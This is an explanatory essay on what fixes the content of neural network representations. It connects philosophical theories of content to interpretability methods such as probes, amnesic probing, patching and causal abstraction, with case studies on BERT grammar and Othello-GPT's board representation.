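# What fixes the content of neural network representations and whether interpretability establishes it

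## What a representation is about, and how anyone can tell

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks in terms people can understand. Researchers often report that some internal state of a network represents something, such as horses, the truth of a sentence or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers have long asked what makes one thing represent another, mostly about minds and brains, and they have no agreed answer. Anyone who claims that a state represents horses faces that question and the more practical one of how to find out whether it does.

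In a fuel gauge, a float in the tank works a variable resistor, and the dashboard dial is essentially a voltmeter, as Control Global's *Sometimes a level instrument is only as smart as the guy doing the calibration* explains. The needle's position represents the fuel level because this mechanism makes it move with the fuel and because designers put it there so that drivers would know how much they have left. The printed E and F serve a separate purpose, which is to let a driver read the needle.

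If a factory swapped the E and F on a fuel gauge, the needle would still point left when the tank was empty, but a driver who trusted the letters would think the tank was full. If the float got stuck instead, the letters would be right, but the needle might stay at half when the tank was empty, so the gauge itself would be wrong about the fuel.

The needle's position is the *vehicle*, the part that does the representing, and the fuel level is its *content*, what the vehicle is about. A *content-fixing factor* is a fact that gives a vehicle its content, whether or not anyone knows it, such as the link to the tank or the designers' purpose. A *recognition factor* is a fact that helps people identify or name the content, such as the letters. Swapping the letters spoils a recognition factor but doesn't change the content. The stuck float causes *misrepresentation*, in which the vehicle represents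 something that is not so.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea makes the same distinction for brains. He says a theory of content should explain what gives a state its content, which is different from how anyone can tell what that content is. People can be good at telling what a state represents while knowing nothing about what makes it represent that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) compares this with water, which everyone can recognise without being an expert on its fundamental nature.

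The gauge is too easy a case in one respect, because people gave it its purpose and E and F mean empty and full only by convention. Philosophers call this kind of meaning derived. Their theories of mental content are meant to explain underived meaning, which thoughts have without any such convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains. A trained network falls between these cases, since developers choose what to train it for but nobody assigns meanings to its internal states one by one.

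### Activations, probes and interventions

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called the *activation*. An activation **a** with *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is another list of *d* numbers, **w**. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the score **w**·**a**, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons encode attributes such as red or a vertical edge. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), many researchers now suspect that networks spread such attributes over many neurons, as directions almost at right angles to one another.

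A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Most probes are linear classifiers or shallow networks (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). To make a linear probe for cats, researchers show the network pictures with and without cats, record the activations, and adjust the weights **w** and a threshold until the pictures with cats tend to score above the threshold and the others below it. If the probe then does well on new pictures, the activations carry information about cats.

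An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an activation to see how it affects the output. Researchers might add a multiple of **w** to **a**, or erase the component of **a** along **w**. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) says that if strengthening a pattern makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

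Researchers want both tools because a system can contain information it doesn't use. Millière (2024) writes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that probing alone gives an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. In neuroscience, many researchers thought a signal in one area of the parietal cortex was important until a team inactivated the area with drugs and found no difference in behaviour. Shea cites this case to show that what an observer can decode may differ from what the brain uses.

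Interpretability researchers use the word *feature* both for parts of a network and for the things outside it that those parts represent. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two of the field's best-known papers. In the 2020 paper on circuits by Chris Olah and colleagues, features are mostly parts of the network, connected by weights, but the paper also mentions neurons that recognise "dog related features", which belong to dogs. In a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, features are mostly things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but occasionally they are directions in activation space. Williams proposes using "vehicle" for what is in the network and "content" for what is outside it, which separates the question of what a model represents from the question of which part of it does the representing. From here on, "feature" always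 means a vehicle that an interpretability method has picked out.

### What could fix the content

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely when there is smoke. On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about in this sense. On causal theories, which are closely related, a state represents whatever typically causes it. The problem is that a state correlates with many things. The position of a fuel gauge's needle, for example, correlates with the fuel level, but also with the height of the float and the voltage at the dial.

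Other theories hold that a state's content depends on what the state does. Roughly, a state stands for cats if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at cats. In one version, conceptual role theory, the inferences that link a state to other states fix its content. On some theories of use, the letters printed on the gauge might help to fix content as well as reveal it, because they affect what a driver does when the needle drops. The theories disagree, among other things, about which facts fix content.

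A third candidate is function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. On teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on what the state, or the system that makes or uses it, is supposed to do. This usually depends on a history of natural selection or learning. A state can keep its content even when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, just as a heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood.

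Another answer is that internal states might represent a domain because the relations among the states match the relations in the domain, as distances between symbols on a map correspond to distances between places on the ground. Shea thinks this structural likeness is plausibly part of what makes something a representation, but that on its own it would make far too many things into representations.

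Finally, content might be whatever the best interpretation of the whole system assigns to it. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended interpretivist views of this kind about human beliefs and desires. Shea points out that attributing beliefs and desires to a colleague lets us predict that they will be at a café in Canberra at ten in the morning three months from now, which nobody could do in practice by tracking the physics of nerves and muscles. The patterns that make such predictions work exist whether or not anyone notices them, so an interpretivist need not think that the interpreter decides the content.

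Chalmers sorts most of these theories by whether they tie a state's content to what brings the state about (*information* principles) or to what the state brings about (*use* principles). He puts informational, causal and teleological theories in the first group, and conceptual role theories and interpretivism in the second. He includes teleological theories in the first group because, as he describes them, they rely on correlations that held while the system was evolving or learning.

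Two of the candidates fit the scheme less well. Some teleosemantic theories, including Ruth Millikan's and David Papineau's, explain content mainly through the "consumer", the subsystem that takes the state as input and acts on it, so they are theories of use at least as much as of information. The other candidate, structural likeness, is missing from Chalmers's list, and Shea argues that exploiting a likeness differs from exploiting a correlation.

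Even so, the grouping is useful here because it matches the two main methods. Probes test for information, and interventions test for use. Chalmers reports that many people believe neither kind of principle is enough alone. Information-based principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use-based principles handle abstract concepts better but often don't determine which of several contents a state has. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the same problem for machine learning, arguing that a serious theory has to explain how a state can have a determinate content when it is statistically related to many things at once.

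The methods match the theories only loosely, though. A probe measures correlations after training, over examples the researchers chose. If content depends on the correlations that shaped the network during training, a high probe score is at best indirect evidence of content.

### What helps people recognise it

A simple format is the first thing that helps researchers find a representation's content. The signal leaving the retina already contains the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, but it is so tangled that no linear classifier can extract it, and later stages of the visual system have to unpack it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Use and usability* to distinguish the information a state carries from its format. A linear probe quickly finds a property that lines up with a single direction, but the same information in a tangled format might escape every probe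 a researcher tries. Format may do more than help researchers find content, since later layers also have to read the activation. Baker and colleagues describe a notion of representation, common in neuroscience, on which a usable format is part of what makes a state a representation.

A second way to tell what a feature represents is to collect the test examples that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) had people describe features of vision models in words, and scored each description for the describer's confidence and for its accuracy. The paper shows features with every combination of high and low confidence and accuracy, so people can be confident about the pattern they see in a few images and still be wrong.

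Identifying content is also easier when people already have a concept and a word for it, but often they don't. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that many features in language models "resist straightforward interpretation" or have activation patterns that fit no human category cleanly. A name can also sound right and be wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of more than 33,000 concepts named by a language model. Its developers worried that the model might give a fluent name to a cluster whose members merely share vocabulary, and that a second model, judging the name from the same evidence, would approve it. Such a mistake would be like the swapped E and F, except that no stopped engine would reveal it. The developers therefore set out to compare the names with ones that people had produced independently.

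Researchers have to decide in advance which properties to look for with probes, and train a new probe for each one. Sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that break activations down into a large stock of features, can find features without such a list, but their results depend on settings that the experimenters choose. Some settings yield a few broad features and others yield many narrow ones. Williams and colleagues note that researchers lack a principled way to decide between the results, and they doubt that there has to be a single right one. If an autoencoder finds one feature for horses under one setting and several features for kinds of horse under another, the difference is in what the researchers can see, since the network has not changed.

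### The horse and the cow at night

Suppose a state in someone's mind becomes active whenever a horse is in view. One night the person sees a cow in a field, and the state becomes active again. We would naturally say the person has mistaken the cow for a horse. But on the simplest causal theory, a state means *horse* only if nothing except horses ever causes it. Because a cow caused this one, it must mean something like *horse or cow at night*. That description fits the cow, so on this theory the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning rules out every other error, because anything that causes the state becomes part of its content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or", and trace its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

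Saying that a state means whatever it correlates with most strongly does not help. Suppose a state becomes active a hundred times, ninety-five times for horses and five times for cows at night. When it is active, the probability of a horse is 0.95, and the probability of a horse or a cow at night is 1. As Shea points out, adding an "or" can never lower the probability, so the longer content always scores at least as high.

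*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, applies the example to networks. It describes an image generator that cleans up noisy pictures and has an activation pattern for horses. Someone feeds it a noisy picture of a cow at night, the pattern becomes active, and the generator turns the picture into a horse. A researcher looking for a pattern that is active only for horses will overlook this one or decide that it represents a mixture of things, when it may be a horse pattern that is sometimes wrong.

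Likewise, a probe that labels such pictures "horse" has the same accuracy whether the probe is bad, the network has made a mistake, or the state has a broader content, such as a large four-legged animal. That broader content would be a *rival content*, a different content that fits the same evidence.

A related problem is to explain why a state is about one of its causes rather than another. When light from a horse reaches the eye, the horse and the pattern of light on the retina both lie on the causal path to the state, yet the state is about the horse. This related problem also arises for an image classifier, since every picture of a horse is also an arrangement of pixels. Roche and Sober argue in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory of content must deal with both problems together, which they call the hard problem for theories that use only causes and probabilities.

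Without the possibility of error, content would no longer explain what people want it to explain. A man who believes it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is will miss his train, and the content of his belief explains both why he misses it and why he reaches the platform about fifteen minutes late. In a sharper case from Baker and colleagues, someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for things on the right. That person's internal states carry just as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so a measure of information alone cannot detect the error. Developers who want to know whether a model was mistaken or was deceiving them also need some sense in which its internal states can be false.

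*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) does not include misrepresentation among its criteria for deciding whether a state is a representation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Chalmers treats misrepresentation as a test that a theory of content has to pass, not as something that settles what a given state is about. Both positions are compatible with the weaker requirement that matters here. A researcher need not show that a state is ever wrong before calling it a representation, but any account of its content has to allow that the state could be wrong.

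One fix is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. Researchers do something similar when they choose clean, typical pictures to test a feature. But this leaves open why the state means *horse* rather than *horse in good light*, and why its meaning in daylight should also hold at night.

The dialogue appeals to function instead. If training shaped a pattern to be active for horses, that is its function even on nights when it performs it badly, just as a fuel gauge with a stuck float is still a fuel gauge. One reader replied that predictions settle the matter better. If the state leads an observer to expect a horse when somebody switches on a flashlight, and the light shows a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal odds, then the state simply meant *horse or cow at night*. The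 reader objected to function because people can be right or wrong about stars and comets, which have no particular importance for anyone's evolutionary fitness. A defender of function could answer that learning gives states functions too. Either way, a researcher who wants to call the night-time activation a mistake needs more than the probe's score. They need evidence about how training shaped the state or what the network goes on to do with it.

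## Grammar in the language model BERT and three tests for representation

BERT is a language model that learned to fill in words missing from sentences. Suppose developers retrain it to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher might say that BERT mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this invented case to ask what would make such an explanation true. Some state in BERT would have to represent parts of speech across many sentences and misrepresent "waltzes" in this one.

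Grammar is an easier case than horses because a word's part of speech is a property of the text BERT receives, so there is no need to explain how a network trained on text could have states about animals. The problem of the cow at night remains, because a state that is active for nouns will also be active for whatever usually accompanies nouns.

Harding divides the network at a chosen layer. The upstream system takes an input *s*, such as a sentence, and computes an activation *h*(*s*). The downstream system computes the output from that activation. Together they perform a task, which Harding treats as a set of inputs plus a measure of how good each output is. The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across those inputs, because a single activation is uninformative without a way of decoding it.

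On Harding's account, this pattern represents a property *Z*, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if it meets three criteria: it carries information about *Z*, the system uses that information to perform the task, and an individual activation could at least in principle misrepresent *Z*. Philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse criteria like these, and Harding's contribution was to say what experiment would test each one.

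### Information is cheap

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If half the nouns in a set of sentences are singular and half are plural, the entropy of number, *H*(*Z*), is 1 bit. The conditional entropy *H*(*Z*|*h*) is the uncertainty that remains on average once someone has seen the activation. The information that the activations carry about number is the difference, called mutual information:

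*I*(*Z*;*h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*)

Researchers can't easily compute *H*(*Z*|*h*) when each activation has hundreds of numbers, but a probe puts a ceiling on it. The probe assigns a probability to each label, and its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of one half loses 1 bit, and a probe that is certain and right loses nothing. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

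expected loss = *H*(*Z*|*h*) + average divergence

The divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true probabilities given the activation. It is never negative, so the expected loss is never less than *H*(*Z*|*h*). It follows that

*I*(*Z*;*h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − expected loss

If a probe for grammatical number has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number, out of a possible 1. A better probe could only raise this lower bound. Researchers estimate the expected loss from test examples, so the bound is only as reliable as the test set.

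The trouble is that correlated properties come along for free. In English, most plural nouns end in "s" and most singular nouns don't. Suppose that in some set of sentences the two properties are each evenly split and agree 95% of the time, with exceptions such as "children" and "bus". Take a state that encodes number perfectly and nothing else. Anyone who reads it can guess the ending correctly 95% of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of

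−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

The state therefore carries about 0.71 bits of information about spelling, although by assumption it encodes only number. A researcher looking for a spelling detector could train a successful probe and conclude that the state encodes spelling.

The figures can sometimes rule out a rival content. A state that encoded only the ending would carry at most 0.71 bits about number, so a number probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the state encodes more than the ending. But a rival property that matched number in 97% of sentences would allow about 0.81 bits, and the same probe could not exclude it. If the state carries full information about both number and the rival property, no probe score can show which of them it represents.

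A probe's success shows even less about a representation when the probe is powerful. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them. To measure this, they invented control tasks. For part of speech, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

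They tested probes on ELMo, another language model of the time. A linear probe got 97.2% of real parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was hardly better at grammar but much better at memorising, so its score on grammar is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and barely lowered accuracy on the real ones.

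The control also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap in accuracy between the real task and the random one was wider on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier for a probe to identify the word.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this after finding that a prompting method that had looked highly selective on other tests still scored 74.5% on the random tags. The assumption is false in terms of mutual information. Each tag depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word carry full information about its tag. The control instead tests whether the probe reads the activations in a way that the rest of the network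 plausibly could. Harding similarly takes control tasks to rule out probes that succeed by memorising, on the assumption that the downstream layers don't work that way.

### Erasing and correcting a property

Harding proposes testing for use by reducing the information an activation carries about a property, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the output gets worse. This requires some account of how the downstream layers extract information about the property. Researchers know every multiplication those layers perform, but they can't tell from this how the layers handle nouns and verbs. So Harding substitutes probes for the downstream system, and requires an intervention to work against every successful probe that is a plausible substitute.

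Harding suggests two constraints on which probes are plausible. The linearity constraint allows only linear probes, since there is evidence that even highly non-linear networks often read properties linearly. The size constraint excludes a probe if a smaller one of the same type does at least as well. Both are open to revision, and Harding says a full account of which probes should count is an unsolved problem.

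With these probes in hand, Harding defines the interventions:

- An *ablate* intervention makes every such probe for the property less certain of its prediction.
- A *modify* intervention moves the probes' predictions towards a label the researcher chooses.
- A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention in which the chosen label is the true one.

Each must also satisfy a control condition by leaving the predictions of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. Harding illustrates the need for this condition with the sentence "The man with the children … at us", where BERT has to supply the verb and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose a researcher erases information about number and BERT becomes indifferent between the two verbs. This could be because BERT was using number, but the result would be the same if the intervention also scrambled BERT's information about which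 noun is the subject.

The output also has to get worse in the expected way. If BERT gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, erasing grammatical number should bring them closer to 50% each. If BERT instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the singular is still far more probable, so the intervention has damaged something else.

The correct intervention tests for misrepresentation. In the sentence about waltzes, researchers would change the activation until the probes classified the word as a noun, then see whether BERT became more likely to accept the sentence. If it did, and the other probes' outputs hadn't changed, the original activation had misrepresented the word. This differs from having no representation of part of speech, which would leave the downstream layers no information to misread.

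No experiment can control for every property or test every plausible probe. Harding treats the definitions as ideals and suggests ways of approaching them, such as training several probes for each property and controlling for any property that might plausibly explain the behaviour. Random interventions of the same size can show how much disturbance to expect from any intervention of that size. The support for a claim about representation then depends on how closely the experiment approaches the ideals.

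### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already tried to test whether BERT uses a property by erasing information about that property from its activations. They trained a linear probe for the property and then projected every activation onto the null space of the probe's weights, the set of activations that the weights map to zero. The probe could then no longer detect the property. A new probe trained on the projected activations can often still recover some information about it, so they repeated the procedure, called iterative null space projection, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

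A linear probe could read twelve coarse parts of speech from BERT's last layer with 92.3% accuracy. Erasing the part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. The starting accuracy was so high because the word to be predicted was included in BERT's input in this experiment. When the researchers supplied the correct parts of speech again and retrained the final step, accuracy rose to 97.3%.

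The errors were also of the expected kind. In a version where the word was hidden, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some places BERT now predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a".

The result was different for information about where phrases begin. A probe could find these beginnings with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing the more common label, but erasing the information raised BERT's word accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. The information was present at that point in the network, but BERT didn't seem to need it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may have already used it. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by erasure, but six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

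Harding has two objections to null space projection as a test of use. It removes only what linear probes can find, and a non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards. It also gives no assurance that other properties survive. Suppose **w** is the direction for number, with length 1, and **v** is the direction for some other property. Removing the component of an activation **a** along **w** changes the score for the other property from **v**·**a** to

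**v**·**a** − (**w**·**a**)(**v**·**w**)

If the activation has a component along **w**, erasing that component leaves the score unchanged only if **v** and **w** are at right angles. If number and spelling lie along nearly the same direction, erasing one erases the other. Harding adds that the method is stronger than it needs to be, because it makes the probe completely uncertain when an ablation only has to make it less certain.

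Williams and colleagues summarise the objection as a failure to distinguish the proposed content from confounding ones. Restoring the correct labels also restores much of the information about anything that closely tracks part of speech, so it doesn't fix this. Elazar and colleagues warned that their classifiers might rely on features that merely correlate with the property.

Later work confirmed that the method also removed a lot of other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the experiments. For two properties, fine-grained part of speech and the grammatical relations between words, removing random directions now hurt BERT more than removing the property did. For fine-grained part of speech, they had applied 765 projections to activations of only 768 numbers, so little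 was left in either case.

They then tried two methods that remove fewer directions, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. LEACE has been proven to leave no linear information about the property. For coarse part of speech, the results were as follows.

| Method of erasure | BERT's word accuracy after erasing coarse part of speech | After removing as many random directions |
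|---|---|---|
| Null space projection, Elazar and colleagues | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Null space projection, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With the starting accuracy at 94.1% in every row, the original drop of 32 points shrinks to between 4 and 7. The smaller drops are better evidence because the random removals now barely reduce accuracy. They support the claim that BERT uses something closely tied to part of speech, but they still don't separate part of speech from its correlates. The average noun differs from the average of everything else in many ways, and mean projection removes the direction that combines all those differences.

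None of these experiments tests for misrepresentation, because that test requires pushing an activation towards a particular label. Gradient methods come closer by repeatedly making the small change to the activation that would most reduce a probe's loss on the true label. Harding proposes building the control condition into this procedure by adding a penalty whenever a step alters what other probes predict.

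### Pathways the network does not normally use

Another common intervention, called patching, replaces an activation, or part of one, with one from a different input. If BERT processes "The keys" with the activation from "The key" and then predicts "is", the patched part seems to carry information about grammatical number. Harding notes that this method assumes, without showing, that the substituted activation represents its original input correctly. That makes patching a poor tool for finding misrepresentation.

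Patching along a single direction has a more basic problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a tiny network that copies a number *x* from input to output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The network therefore passes *x* to the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0.

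We can now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input of 5. They differ by 4 on the first unit, and the patch splits that difference equally between the first and second units, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network gives the same output as if *x* had been changed to 5, even though the third unit, the only one that normally carries *x* to the output, still has the value 1.

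They found something similar in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. The model should supply "Mary" to complete a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody. They searched one layer and found a direction that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching along it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the model's main stream of activations. Patching along this one reversed the preference on average, and most of the effect remained when they removed the disconnected part.

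In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such cases illusions. They apply the same test to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the right answer, and the unit fails. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output leaves only a fifth of the patch's effect, so the output is 1.8 when it should be 5. They also think the GPT-2 result is weak, because patching along the suspicious direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift matters when several components contribute to the same answer.

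The reply shows that this test can reject a faithful direction, but not that a successful patch is enough to identify one. In the tiny network, patching the third unit and patching the misleading direction have the same effect on the output, so researchers can't tell from the output which of them carries *x* when nobody intervenes. To find out, they need to trace which parts vary with the input and affect the output when the network runs normally.

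The choice of mapping matters as much as the choice of direction. In causal abstraction, researchers write down a simple algorithm for a task and look for a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap the value of a variable between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs that task. The proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still produce every output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

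The proof alone doesn't guarantee that a mapping found from limited data will work on new inputs. But on a version of the Mary and John task, flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and couldn't do the task. Accuracy was over 80% for small random networks built for a simpler logical task. A perfect score under such a mapping therefore doesn't show whether the network learned the variable. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only on the fully trained model, which suggested that allowing only linear mappings might solve the problem.

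In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, showed in *Parasite Features* that it doesn't. They start with an ordinary English model in which some direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. But a linear mapping can pick out a direction halfway between that neuron and the verb direction. Patching along it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" can then change "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender.

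The team also found such features in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, by training interventions with linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. Unlike the dormant direction in the tiny network, the direction that steers the model here can be one it uses all the time, and the patch ties that direction to an unrelated concept. They conclude that a feature must behave like the algorithm under intervention to be faithful, but that this is not sufficient.

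Harding's control condition would catch the gender case if the researcher thought to control for number, because the patch would also change a number probe's predictions. The condition is less reliable in general. *Parasite Features* reports directions in trained models that change a verb's number without separating singular from plural inputs. A probe learns from differences between inputs, so it may give no weight to such a direction, and a patch could act through that direction without changing any probe's predictions.

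### What passing all three tests establishes

If a pattern of activations in BERT passed Harding's tests for number, researchers would know that the pattern carries information about number, that erasing this information makes BERT worse at choosing verb forms, and that correcting it repairs some mistakes. This would be good evidence that BERT's later layers rely on the pattern for agreement. Researchers could then justifiably explain a particular error by saying that the activation represented the wrong number, and developers would know where to intervene.

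It would not show that the content is number and nothing else. Suppose a state tracks whether the noun ends in "s", and later layers choose the verb accordingly. Given "The children", the state indicates no "s" and the model writes "waves". A researcher testing for number intervenes to correct the state. The probes' output changes to "plural", the verb changes to "wave", and the state appears to have misrepresented the number of "children". But one could equally say that the state was right about the spelling and the later layers used it badly. The test measured the state against number from the start because the researcher supplied the true labels for number.

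Here the control condition should reveal the problem, because any intervention that changed the number probes' predictions would also change the spelling probes' predictions. Harding suggests running the experiment on inputs where number and spelling don't match, such as "children" and "bus". If the model has a separate state for each property, this can show which one it uses to choose the verb. If a single state serves for both, Harding accepts that there may be no fact of the matter about which property it represents.

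For this reason Harding calls the criteria "important building blocks" of a theory of representation, not necessary and sufficient conditions, and says that by themselves they do little to make content determinate. But Harding allows that machine learning researchers could, in practice, treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. The criteria are meant to suit several theories, including teleosemantics and conceptual role theories, each of which would add something of its own. Theories based on structural likeness would need different experiments, since none of the three criteria tests for it.

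A theory of content could add a reason for choosing the task. Harding stipulates it, so what a state represents depends on the task the researcher has in mind. If the task is to produce the right verb form, number is a better candidate than spelling for what the state represents, because English verbs agree with the number of their subject however the noun is spelled. On Shea's theory, which ties content to tasks that learning or selection has stabilised, the history of training would determine the task.

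## The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, a short program can work out the correct position after every move and which moves would be legal if one disc were different. This makes the game more manageable than English, where nobody could list every property that goes along with whether a noun is singular or plural. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made use of this in *Emergent World Representations* by training a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the game.

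In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter several parts of the board. Othello-GPT received each game only as a list of the squares played, such as E6 or A4, and learned to predict the next square. The lists left out who owned which disc and which discs had flipped. The model was not given the rules, or even the fact that the squares form a grid.

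Li and colleagues trained one version of the model on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training, 5.17% after training on the championship games, and 0.01% after training on the random games. To check that the model hadn't just memorised games, they trained it again without any game that begins on C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games that weren't in its training data.

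### Reading and editing the squares

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to tell from an activation whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear way.

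They then tested whether the model uses this information. They left the list of moves unchanged and adjusted an activation step by step until the probe's reading of one square switched, for example from white to black. They repeated the edit at every later layer, because those layers can still draw on the original moves and may undo the change. In one example, the next layer switched the square back, and the change lasted only after they had repeated the edit at later layers.

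For an altered board with *N* legal moves, Li and colleagues compared those moves with the model's *N* most probable moves and counted every wrong or missing move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the model's predictions without any edit averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. Editing the activations cut the average to 0.12. On 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, editing cut it from 2.59 to 0.06.

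### From black and white to "mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but changed the disc labels from black and white to "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. With black and white, linear probes had reached at most 75.0%, and even non-linear probes at most 98.7%.

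A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's turns, and let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

*c* = *t* × *m*

Suppose the model stores *m* along some direction. A high score along it means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns, so over a whole game the score carries almost no information about colour. Giving a linear probe *t* as well doesn't help, because colour is the product of *m* and *t*, and no weighted sum of two numbers gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so it can recover the colour even if the model never stored it.

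The earlier evidence therefore fitted both labels. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other, so an activation that also records the turn carries as much information about colour as about ownership. The edits didn't distinguish the two labels either. On black's turn, changing E6 from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine", and Li and colleagues' method calculated a new adjustment for every position.

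Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler edit. At each layer, they added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" on a given square to the activation. The direction is the same whoever is about to move, so adding it makes a disc black on black's turns and white on white's. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the step-by-step method. Adding the direction for "empty", as if the square had never been played, cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found parts of the network that attend only to every second move, some to one player's moves and some to the other's, as one would expect if the model tracks the two players rather than the two colours.

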